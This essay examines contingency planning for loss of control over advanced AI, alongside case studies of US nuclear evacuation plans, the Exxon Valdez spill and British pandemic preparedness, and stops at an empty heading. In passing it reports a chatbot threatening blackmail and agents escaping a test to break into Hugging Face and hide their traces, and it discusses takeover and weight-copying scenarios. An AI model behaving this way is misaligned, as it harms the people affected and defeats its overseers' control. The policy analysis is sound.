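# Planning for Loss of Control over AI Without Assuming It Will Happen

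## What it means to plan for an event without predicting it

Contingency planning means deciding in advance who will do what, and with what authority, if a particular event occurs. Hospitals do it for power cuts, central banks for the failure of a large lender, and coastal towns for floods that may not come in anyone's lifetime. In the last few years, governments, AI companies and researchers have begun to write such plans for the possibility that people lose control of an advanced AI system. Most of these planners do not claim that this will happen, and they disagree about whether anyone can usefully estimate its probability.

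### What counts as losing control

AI systems often misbehave, so "loss of control" needs a fairly strict meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term only when nobody controls a general-purpose AI system (or several of them) any longer, and people could get control back only at extreme cost or not at all. (General-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task.) Similarly, if oil catches fire in a pan and the cook puts a lid on it, something has gone wrong but the cook is still in control. Once the fire has spread to the roof, nobody in the house can control it, and a fire brigade has to put it out, perhaps after most of the house has burned.

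Under this definition, a chatbot that threatens to blackmail a user, as an early version of one leading product did, has malfunctioned but has not caused a loss of control. Other definitions differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires "no clear path to regaining control", so the test is whether anyone knows a way to regain it, however difficult that would be. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) drops the assumption that an AI system must gain the control that people lose, since enough disruption could leave nobody in control. The Safety Report's chapter covers only active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, and leaves out passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer exercise control.

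The phrase "loss of control" is also often used more loosely. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, apply it to events such as an incident in July 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that take actions with little human direction) got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan say the agents were still far from causing serious harm and hid their traces badly, so the break-in doesn't meet the strict definition.

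Experts disagree about how likely the strict version is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require a system with the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do damage. In February 2026 the report judged that agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause it. The July break-in and the year's progress have made that judgement partly out of date, but they have not settled how likely loss of control is.

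### The parts of a plan

An office fire plan has everything a contingency plan needs. The trigger is the alarm. A fire warden has the authority to empty the building without first asking the chief executive. The actions include taking the stairs and shutting off the gas. For communication, one person calls the fire brigade and another counts heads. For recovery, the plan names who decides when it is safe to go back in.

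Each part of an emergency plan is harder to prepare for AI than for a fire. A trigger might be evidence that a model has copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to machines its developer does not control, which is much harder to detect than smoke. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, notes that responders may have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, but that cutting off a data centre because officials think it is the source of a disruptive agent is much more complicated. Without preparation, responders could end up negotiating with several parties while the damage spreads. They may also not know what to switch off, since one data centre can run many customers' work at once. Responders also need a backup way to communicate in case the incident has taken down their own systems.

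The order of the actions also matters. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from neutralising the threat, which removes its cause. Recovery comes only after both, because if operators reconnect the network while a dormant copy of the system survives on a forgotten machine, the incident can start again. This sequence resembles the cycle that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends for computer break-ins, which starts with preparation and ends with a review of what happened.

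Containment, neutralising and recovery happen after something has gone wrong. Prevention makes the event less likely, as sound wiring does for a house fire. Preparedness is what people put in place beforehand so that the response works, such as extinguishers, drills and a fire warden's authority. Resilience, which is broader than either, is the ability of a society or system to keep working, limit harm and recover when prevention has failed. Much of it, such as spare capacity or a manual way to run a water plant, is not designed for a particular event. The categories overlap, since resilience might also help with prevention. Gruetzemacher suggests that strong resilience might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because it could not be confident of success.

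### A plan does not assert its trigger

A town might adopt a rule that the police close the bridge if the river passes four metres. Adopting the rule does not require predicting that the river will rise that high, so a resident who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 30% can both vote for it. Moving the town uphill, by contrast, makes sense only if a flood is likely enough or bad enough, and it changes everybody's life whether or not a flood comes.

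Some AI policies place demands on companies only if a problem arises, while others impose burdens immediately. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that US officials draft a plan now for compelling AI companies to share information and submit to testing, in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. Companies would not have to comply with anything unless that happened. A worldwide halt to building more capable systems would impose burdens from the first day, so justifying it requires assuming that catastrophe will happen, or at least that there is a serious chance of it.

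Most real measures fall between these. The share of a measure's burden, financial or otherwise, that falls before the trigger is a decent rough guide to how much the measure depends on a forecast. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan list features that should raise the standard of justification for a government measure: it restricts people because of harms that officials merely anticipate, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. A shutdown power that officials may use only after an incident has begun largely avoids the first objection but can easily face the other two.

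A conditional plan also assumes that someone will notice the event has occurred in time to act, and that the planned action will help. Neither is a safe assumption for loss of control over AI. Gruetzemacher describes detection and verification as crucial but leaves them outside the framework, and accepts that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions.

People cannot do any of this work once the event has begun. *Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal that treats the capabilities of future AI as profoundly uncertain, argues that a government needs years to build the capacity to oversee advanced AI systems, so it cannot wait to see which ones arrive. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also finds, across its research on advanced AI, that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it begins.

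### What an unlikely event is worth preparing for

Planners can test whether a plan is worth its cost without first agreeing on the odds of the event. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan for suspending AI systems in the power grid costs $50 million over its life and would avoid $20 billion of loss if the event occurred in that time. The expected saving is the probability of the event multiplied by $20 billion, so it equals the cost when the probability is 0.25% ($50 million divided by $20 billion), or one in 400. A minister then only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below 0.25%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

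Now suppose that the same switches and training also shorten ordinary outages, and save $60 million that way. The plan comes out $10 million ahead at a probability of zero. This is a no-regret measure, one worth its cost even if the feared event never occurs. People who disagree completely about AI can support it, provided that the $60 million is real. (Advocates of a plan have every reason to find side benefits for it, so this is the number to check first.)

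The saving in the example depends on the plan working. If it worked only one time in ten, the expected saving would fall to $2 billion per event, and the break-even probability without the side benefit would rise to 2.5%. A plan that nobody has tested could easily be that unreliable.

A more basic problem is that nobody may know which side of the line the probability is on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a grounded estimate needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or an exact model, as poker players have. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so estimates rest on forecasters' personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. If one forecaster says 0.001% and another says 10%, the expected saving in the example is $200,000 or $2 billion, so the arithmetic can't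 settle whether the plan is a waste of money or a bargain.

The method also fails when losses are very large. If we replace the $20 billion with a figure for human extinction, say $10 quadrillion, the $50 million plan breaks even at one chance in 200 million, and a $1 trillion programme breaks even at one in 10,000. Almost any measure passes the test, so it no longer helps anyone choose between measures. The problem is worse if a measure might backfire, because even a minute chance that it makes extinction more likely outweighs everything else in the sum. Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this objection, arguing that a policy's consequences are uncertain in direction as well as size, and that sums involving infinite losses tend to end in absurdity.

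The break-even figure compares the plan with doing nothing, but a finance ministry compares it with other uses of the money, such as flood defences. If $50 million of flood defences would bring a net gain of $150 million, the AI plan is the better purchase only if the probability of loss of control is above 1%, or above 0.7% when the plan's side benefit is counted. So even a no-regret measure can be the wrong thing to buy. It can also be aimed at the wrong event, as Britain's pandemic plan was before 2020.

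The arithmetic seems most useful for cheap plans against large but limited losses, and it is close to useless for deciding whether to halt AI development.

### Anticipation and resilience

If nobody can say which event is coming, there is a case for spending less on preparing for particular events and more on the general ability to cope. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic version of this case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, the attempt to predict dangers and stop them before they do damage, from resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they have appeared and to learn from them. He thought anticipation made sense where people can predict the danger and know a safe remedy. Where they can't, he argued, most of what they spend on guarding against guesses is wasted, which leaves them with less wealth, skill and spare capacity to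 deal with whatever does happen. He particularly opposed "trial without error", the demand that a technology be proved harmless before anyone may try it, because he thought people mostly find out what is harmful by trying.

Jackson applies this thinking to national AI strategy, starting from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so tightly coupled that nobody has time to step in. AI agents act fast and unpredictably, and companies are adding them to systems that already fit Perrow's description. Jackson concludes that countries should expect a steady run of AI accidents, most far less severe than a national catastrophe, and that prevention alone will not be enough.

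The strategic argument concerns a country's net gain from AI after accident losses. Jackson imagines two countries that adopt the same technology, one of them later but with accident costs 5% lower. In an invented example, a country that gains 100 a year from AI and loses 102 to accidents is 2 worse off each year. With accident costs 5% lower, it would be about 3 better off each year, which over time can outweigh a rival's head start. When gains and losses are nearly equal, a small difference in resilience determines whether a country gains or loses overall.

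The measures are ordinary. A firm can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour. An infrastructure operator can keep a manual way of running the system. A household can keep some money in an account that its AI agent cannot reach. Many of these measures work even when no one knows whether a person, a hostile state or an AI agent caused the trouble, which is an advantage in the first hours of an incident.

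Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay on extraordinary intervention, argue that governments don't do more to build resilience because of the way governments work. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government is not known for handling well. Restricting a handful of AI companies takes one decision by the executive branch, and the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. That makes restriction tempting even where resilience would do more good.

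Jackson acknowledges a limit to the argument. The paper sets human extinction aside to concentrate on the outcomes in between, and it explicitly does not argue against prevention. It therefore supports preparing for AI accidents much more strongly than preparing for loss of control in the strict sense. Wildavsky's argument has a related gap, because people can learn only from errors they survive.

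Gruetzemacher distinguishes two cases, based on the two halves of the Safety Report's definition. If regaining control would be extremely costly, people need a response plan. If it would be impossible, a response plan is no use and the only option is prevention. But some measures might move a scenario from the second case to the first. Gruetzemacher's examples include physical shutdown controls that only people can operate at power facilities, which would rely on limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Resilience also makes a response easier to order, because an official who knows that hospitals and food supplies can get through a network shutdown is more likely to authorise one in time. This claim about officials is plausible but not yet supported by evidence.

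### Agreeing on a plan while disputing the scenario

People who favour preparation do not all make the same forecast. CNAS warns against policies "built solely on speculative fears", but also says the United States cannot risk an AI-driven disaster. It proposes that the federal government build awareness of what AI systems can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and readiness to contain an incident. It argues that waiting for full evidence would fail because safeguards take time to develop. A disaster could also set the AI industry back for decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. CNAS wants AI development to go faster, and much of its argument for preparation would hold even if loss of control turned out to be impossible.

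*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that nobody can know the path AI will take, and that national security leaders should be ready to adapt their plans "whether one is bullish or bearish" about it. As evidence, it says that American policymakers could see many of the forces behind the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take and had to improvise. On this reading, assuming the worst is a way to choose which scenarios to rehearse, and it doesn't require believing that they will happen.

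Narayanan and Kapoor are a harder test because they doubt the scenario itself. They call catastrophic misalignment (disaster from an AI system whose behaviour conflicts with what people intended) a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and more measurement resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, since no observation made today would settle it. They doubt the scenario mainly because of how organisations adopt technology. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

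"AI as Normal Technology" supports many preparations, including early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because they help however AI develops. The value of one group of its proposals depends on which forecast is right. Releasing AI models openly and spreading control among many actors would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The paper recommends these measures cautiously, with readiness to change course.

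The July 2026 break-in damaged the argument from adoption. The agents got out during testing, when a cautious organisation is supposed to be finding out what it can trust them with. In their September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also count the episode partly in their favour, because the bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm, as one would expect if trouble arrives gradually. Both readings seem fair, but one episode can't show that the next warning will come as early.

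Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the idea of recovery. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers normally solve difficult problems by failing, studying the failure and trying again, but that a superintelligent AI (one that outperforms people at nearly every mental task) would leave nobody to try again. Safety methods that had worked on weaker systems would get their first real test on a system able to defeat them. If they are right, only prevention can work, and they want governments to agree to stop anyone from building such a system. Anyone who accepts this argument has little use for a recovery plan and some reason to fear that it will make people feel safer than they are.

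Their conclusion depends on the claim that the first serious failure would be final, which is much of what other experts dispute. The conclusion also leaves out weaker systems, which could do billions of dollars of damage without being able to defeat everyone who tried to stop them. Some preparation would be necessary even on their view. To enforce a halt, governments would have to know where the large collections of AI chips are and be able to switch them off. An emergency shutdown would require the same knowledge and ability.

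## American plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war

From the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, the main American plan for protecting civilians in a nuclear war, called Crisis Relocation Planning, was to move them out of the cities before the war started. People could support the plan without predicting a war. No president ordered an evacuation, so nobody knows how well one would have worked, but auditors and reporters left a good record of how much of the plan existed.

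### Moving 145 million people

Most of the detail comes from *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), founded in 1979, had identified about 400 areas at high risk in a large attack, including 63 with missiles, bombers or missile submarines and about 250 metropolitan areas. About 145 million people, two-thirds of the population, lived in the 400 areas. In a crisis, the president and the state governors would tell them to leave for "host areas" in the surrounding country. FEMA believed that up to 80% of Americans could then survive the initial attack, against about 40% with existing defences, a difference of nearly 90 million people in a population of roughly 220 million.

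The figure depended on FEMA's assumption that three to seven days would pass between the evacuation order and the attack. FEMA considered a surprise attack very unlikely, because Soviet leaders would want to evacuate their own cities first, which would take at least a week and reveal their intention. *The Soviet Crisis Relocation Program* (Goure, 1983), a study written for FEMA, reports that evacuation had long been part of Soviet civil defence, but that doesn't show that every war would have begun with one. Even with a week's warning, if the president took three days to be sure what a Soviet evacuation meant, only four would be left to evacuate American cities.

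*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by Congress's advisory Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that evacuation would save many lives under three conditions. People had to have time to find or build shelter, the areas taking them in could not become new targets, and the attack had to fall on the places they had left. Soviet commanders could have made the last two conditions fail by aiming some of their missiles where the evacuees had gone.

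The Texas Observer (1980) reported that planners in Texas usually assigned host towns two evacuees per resident, so a town of 5,000 would have taken in 10,000 people. The state had only what one of its officials called a "hasty" plan for Dallas, Galveston and several other cities, which covered how people would leave but not who would house them. Nationally, FEMA's "initial" plans covered the journey and the reception. Its "enhanced" plans were supposed to arrange the food, medical supplies, police and fire services that evacuees would need during their stay, but nobody had finished one by 1984.

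### The cities that refused

Communities could choose whether to take part. By June 1982, only 39 had rejected key parts of the programme, mostly the relocation planning, but they included New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Houston.

John Caswell, Houston's assistant director of civil defence, told the Texas Observer that traffic would make it virtually impossible to move everyone out in time. He said about 15% of the workforce already spent two hours a day crossing the city. State planners drew up a plan for Houston anyway. Their best argument was that frightened people would flee with or without a plan, and that prepared routes and shelters would be better than none. This argument seems sound but incomplete. A plan that moved only half of Houston would still have been worth having, provided the other half weren't stuck on the highway when the fallout arrived.

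Local governments more often neglected evacuation planning than refused to take part in it. GAO found that most helped state planners write a plan but then did little to make it usable, because they cared more about natural disasters and industrial accidents. Virginia had assigned some of its counties to take evacuees from Maryland and Washington, with almost no coordination among the three. Planners in several states worried that federal mobilisation plans would conflict with theirs, for example if the Defense Department restricted the use of highways needed for evacuation.

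By the autumn of 1983, state planners had completed 1,489 of the 3,135 initial plans, but only 5 of the 30 most populous risk areas had one. States tended to start with smaller places because they were easier, and FEMA had told them to give priority to the areas around strategic bases. FEMA asked for $252 million for civil defence in fiscal year 1983, but Congress gave it $148 million, with nothing for stocking shelters. State and local officials told the auditors that the low funding made them doubt the federal government's commitment, which discouraged them from doing more themselves.

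GAO called the programme's feasibility "questionable", but it did not examine FEMA's assumptions about warning and survival. The audit therefore shows that the programme was far from ready, but not whether a well-funded version would have worked. More money could have paid for planners and food, though it is harder to see how it could have provided a week's warning. The programme did not last long enough to settle the question. According to a New York Times report cited by SurvivalBlog, a website for people who prepare for disasters, the planning "had been largely eliminated" by 1985.

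### Fantasy documents

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, calls plans like this one "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He argues that organisations use these plans, for disasters nobody has experience of handling, to persuade audiences that dangerous systems are safe and that experts are in charge. One example is the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war, which set out who would replace managers who died. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write the letters.

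The persuasion works by analogy, as Guillén (2001) explains in a review of the book. An electricity company knows how to deal with storms because they happen all the time. It has little or no experience of reactor accidents, so it borrows the storm plan and presents an accident as a larger emergency of the same kind. This makes something deeply uncertain look like an ordinary, manageable risk. Clarke argues that organisations produce these plans because regulators, courts, local governments and protesters all press them to show that they have one, not because executives conspire.

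Crisis relocation fits this account only in part. FEMA claimed an ability it had no relevant experience to support, but the claim reassured few people in Houston or New York. Guillén also points out that Clarke sometimes says fantasy documents change nothing and sometimes says they make disaster more likely, because people who trust the plan become less vigilant. Clarke accepts that realistic planning has reduced the harm from several disasters, so the argument needs a way to tell fantasy documents from realistic plans before a disaster. Crisis relocation can't provide one because the war never happened, so an oil spill that did happen is a more useful case.

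### The plan for Prince William Sound

The oil companies that owned the trans-Alaska pipeline operated it through a joint company, Alyeska, which had promised to lead the immediate response to tanker spills in Prince William Sound. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef there and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil. Clarke went to Alaska that summer and compared the plan with the response in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989).

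Alyeska had foreseen the accident fairly well. At the insistence of state regulators, its plan included a spill of 8.4 million gallons, a scenario that Skinner and Reilly (1989) describe as "remarkably similar" to the real one in *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, a report to the president. The problem was that Alyeska's planners assumed the response would take place in light winds, low waves and good visibility, with flawless communication and every agency doing its part on time. They expected crews to recover half the oil at sea.

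On the night of the spill, the barge that carried the booms (floating barriers that hold oil in place) was empty because it was about to be replaced, and reloading it delayed its arrival by ten hours. Responders had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but needed nearly 500,000 for an effective response. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour had stopped work around the ship. Some Alaskans thought the plan was sound but carried out too slowly, since the water had been calm for the first two days. Clarke disagrees, and the dispersant figures support him, because faster decisions could not have made up for having less than 1% of the dispersant needed.

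Alyeska called a spill of this size "highly unlikely". In 1986 it had told the state to expect one every 241 years, which implies a chance of about 12% over the terminal's planned 30 years of operation. Tankers had crossed the sound safely more than 8,700 times in 12 years, according to the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990). Clarke argues that this record led companies and regulators to filter out bad news, a habit he calls the "disqualification heuristic". Skinner and Reilly came to a similar view, writing that the plans had "an unreal quality" and arguably encouraged complacency. Guillén asks whether such documents do active harm. This is evidence that they can, though nobody can say how much more careful people would have been without a plan.

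After the spill, the state ordered Alyeska to build a system that could handle 10 million gallons. The company had to keep at least 12 responders on duty at all times, send two escort vessels with every loaded tanker, and begin containing a spill within two hours. Alyeska had 38 days to comply or risk the closure of the terminal. It produced an interim plan in time, so it could evidently get much of what had been missing in March once it was required to.

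### Whether readiness invites the war

Another objection to crisis relocation was that, even if it worked perfectly, a government that expected most of its citizens to survive might take more risks in a crisis, and its opponent might fear that it would. In *The Lie of "Crisis Relocation"*, published in the magazine Dissent, Louis René Beres described the programme as part of a "provocative nuclear strategy". President Reagan gave critics some grounds for this reading by announcing the extra civil defence spending as part of a plan to strengthen America's nuclear forces.

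FEMA's own reasoning also supports the objection. If American officials would read a Soviet evacuation as a sign of a coming attack, Soviet officials could read an American one the same way and might strike before it was complete. FEMA replied that without a plan the United States would be open to coercion, since the Soviet Union could evacuate its cities and then make demands. Both arguments are coherent, and no crisis tested either. The objection seems much stronger against ordering an evacuation than against having a plan for one.

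Critics also thought that civil defence made nuclear war easier to contemplate at home. One government film warned that "the greatest danger is hopelessness" and assured viewers that "protection is possible", according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Last Picture Show*. The Texas Observer concluded that the country should focus on preventing a nuclear war instead of managing one. But planners in Texas were not negotiating with Moscow, so it isn't obvious that stopping their work would have helped.

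### What else the money bought

Defenders of civil defence could also argue that it helped with ordinary emergencies. The federal government paid the full cost of items that were mainly for nuclear attack, such as relocation plans and shelter surveys. It shared with states and towns the cost of "dual-use" items that could also be used in floods and storms, including warning systems, training and the control rooms from which officials direct a response. In 1980 Congress required that the programme be adaptable to natural disasters, and in fiscal year 1984 FEMA began to introduce an Integrated Emergency Management System. This was a form of all-hazards planning, which uses the same people, communications and procedures for every kind of emergency.

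This is a good defence of part of the budget, and a fair example of a no-regret measure. It doesn't defend the relocation plans, because a town could have bought sirens for floods without planning to receive 10,000 evacuees. Congress might not have paid for the sirens without the nuclear threat, and the budget's history gives this some support. Civil defence spending peaked at over $900 million (in 1982 dollars) around the Berlin and Cuban crises of the early 1960s, and was falling again by 1964.

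All-hazards planning also has a weakness, as Clarke's argument shows. Shared procedures are useful because emergencies resemble one another, but it is easy to overestimate how similar they are. A county that has coped with several floods has learned rather little about fallout.

### Telling a working plan from a symbolic one

Rehearsal is a better guide to whether a plan will work than length, detail or official approval. Alyeska's oil spill plan failed despite having 248 pages and the state's approval. Nobody could practise emptying Houston, but GAO suggested that FEMA complete every part of the programme in a few places and see what went wrong. A rehearsal must also be one that the organisation can fail. Alyeska held drills for years, but a state official who watched one in June 1986 said that staff had spent at least a week beforehand getting the equipment to work. He wanted the next drill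 to be held unannounced at ten o'clock on a January night. Skinner and Reilly found that the company had not made adequate use of the criticism it received after its exercises.

Resources are the easiest thing to check, because an inspector can compare the equipment list with what is actually there. A state official who did this at Alyeska's terminal in December 1977 found that 137 of the 170 items were broken or missing.

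Relevant experience is harder to judge. Somebody must have done the same job at a similar scale and in similar conditions, so cleaning up small spills in a harbour does not count as experience of a large spill at sea. If nobody has the relevant experience, the planners can at least admit it. Clarke thinks society would be safer if organisations said frankly what they cannot control.

Finally, a named person should be able to warn that the plan will fail, and the warning should have some effect. Dan Lawn, a state official in Valdez, warned in July 1982 that Alyeska's figures for recovering oil were 80% too high, but the state approved the plan six months later. In April 1984 Jim Woodle, who ran marine operations at the terminal, gave Alyeska's president a letter expressing "serious doubt" that the company could clean up a medium or large spill. Alyeska dismissed him within hours. Caswell was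 in a better position, because Houston was free to refuse and he could explain in public why it had. Refusals like Houston's were probably the best information FEMA had about whether its plan would work.

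## British pandemic planning before 2020

Britain rehearsed its plan for an influenza pandemic much more honestly than Alyeska rehearsed its plan for an oil spill. Ministers and officials tested the plan in a large exercise in 2016, and the report on the exercise stated that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. Most of the problems remained when Covid-19, a different disease from the one in the plan, arrived just over three years later.

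### How influenza came first

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the government's risk assessments called pandemic influenza the most serious civil emergency facing the country. As Hallett (2024) explains in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, officials judged risks by likelihood and impact. They counted three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century and put the chance of another at 3% a year, or about 26% over a decade. They thought a severe one could kill 750,000 people.

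The figure of 750,000 deaths came from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of an emergency that planners use to work out what they would need. It isn't a forecast, and worse outcomes are possible. The 2014 and 2016 assessments excluded anything with less than a one in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years. The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* based its scenario on the record of twentieth-century influenza, with up to 50% of the population having symptoms and up to 2.5% of those people dying. In a population of 67 million, that is up to 837,500 deaths.

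The Department of Health wanted local planners and central government to work from the same assumptions. This avoids confusion, but if an assumption is wrong, everyone's plans share the error. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, had already worried that people would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction.

The risk assessments had a separate scenario for new infectious diseases other than influenza. In 2019 its estimate was 200 deaths, compared with 820,000 for influenza. Officials had based the scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that caused outbreaks in several countries in 2002 and 2003 but killed fewer than 800 people worldwide. The government's advisers on dangerous pathogens had called an outbreak of this kind likely, but said they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. Planners used the estimate without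 this caveat, so they had no scenario for a new disease that killed tens or hundreds of thousands. By June 2023, Britain had officially recorded over 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19.

### Planning to cope

The 2011 strategy was the only pandemic strategy for the whole United Kingdom, and nobody updated it before Covid-19. It assumed that stopping a new virus would almost certainly be impossible and that local measures would not reliably buy time. The aim was to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal and rely on them to follow advice voluntarily, with legal restrictions as a last resort.

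The strategy planned for a disease that nobody could stop, which was worth doing, but it offered very little for one that people could stop or at least slow down. It did not provide for testing, contact tracing or quarantine on a national scale, or discuss when a lockdown might be justified. There was no economic plan either. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had planned for a whole population staying at home for months. The government estimates that its spending on Covid-19 will exceed £376 billion.

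Officials believed they could adapt the flu strategy to other diseases, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The risk assessments also repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for it, she received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use, and she was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

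### Exercise Cygnus

More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. They came from 13 government departments, the health services, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes it as a command-post exercise, in which people mostly stay at their usual desks and handle an invented crisis by telephone and email. It centred on four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, two of them chaired by a minister. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths, with a vaccine ordered but not yet delivered.

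Public Health England drew 22 lessons in its report. It concluded that the command structure was sound, but that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans cited in the 2011 strategy no longer existed. Some organisations had nothing in writing and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care (care homes and similar services), but local responders doubted that social care could take them. Participants considered mass burials, and rules for deciding which patients to treat, without any evidence of how the public would react.

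Because the exercise began in week seven, nobody practised stopping the disease early. A smaller exercise, Alice, had come closer to practising this in February 2016. Its scenario began with three patients with MERS, a much deadlier coronavirus, and grew to 50 cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before and discussed quarantine. They agreed 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it completed neither the paper nor the comparison.

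### What happened to the lessons

In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed Cygnus and agreed that officials should consider more radical ways to control transmission, including encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home. Two months later a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board drew up a work plan that left these ideas out. The ministerial committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when civil servants were busy preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

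By January 2020 officials had drafted an emergency bill and done some of the work on handling large numbers of deaths, but they had not finished the plans for expanding hospital and social care capacity or the review of the 2011 strategy. Officials counted 14 of the 22 lessons as still incomplete in June 2020, so the position in January was probably no better. A progress table released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists a "sleeping" research contract for quick telephone surveys of the public's reaction once a pandemic began. The contract was a cheap and sensible measure, but planners could learn nothing from it beforehand.

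Few outsiders could press for more, because the report was secret. Official advice released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) records that four government bodies had refused every request for it. The association representing local councils saw it only in 2020, after another organisation went to court. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, said he found it "reassuring" to learn that a board was dealing with the matter.

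An honest rehearsal is therefore not enough. Alyeska improved after the state threatened to close its terminal, but no one faced consequences when the readiness board's first deadline passed in early 2018.

### The inquiry's verdict

Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, reported in July 2024 that the United Kingdom had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Planners had relied too much on one scenario, neglected prevention, and paid too little attention to the harm the response itself might do. Hallett disagrees with several witnesses who called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. She points out that SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses were dangerous, but accepts that nobody could reasonably expect full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale.

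Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said that it did not have the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios. This is a fair defence for not having a detailed plan for every disease, but a weaker one against the charge that nobody asked what would happen if the next pandemic wasn't influenza, because a few people could have considered that question in an afternoon.

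Hallett made ten recommendations. She said governments should assess a range of scenarios and rewrite their emergency strategy, then reassess it and hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. They should publish the findings of each exercise within three months and a plan of action within six. She also recommended outside "red teams" to find fault with official plans, and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

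The government had made some changes before the report appeared. It set up a National Situation Centre in 2021 to gather data for emergencies, and included broader pandemic scenarios in its 2022 risk assessment. Its Resilience Framework of the same year promised further reform, but Hallett found it short of detail, money and urgency, with some deadlines as late as 2030. Governments had replied to the recommendations by 17 January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. In 2026 the government carried out a National Capabilities Assessment, which examined all 23 of its emergency response capabilities and used a red team for the first time. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) describes this as an addition to the older ranking of risks by likelihood and impact, which remains in use and treats AI as a gradual influence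 rather than a sudden emergency.

### Do high scores predict good responses?

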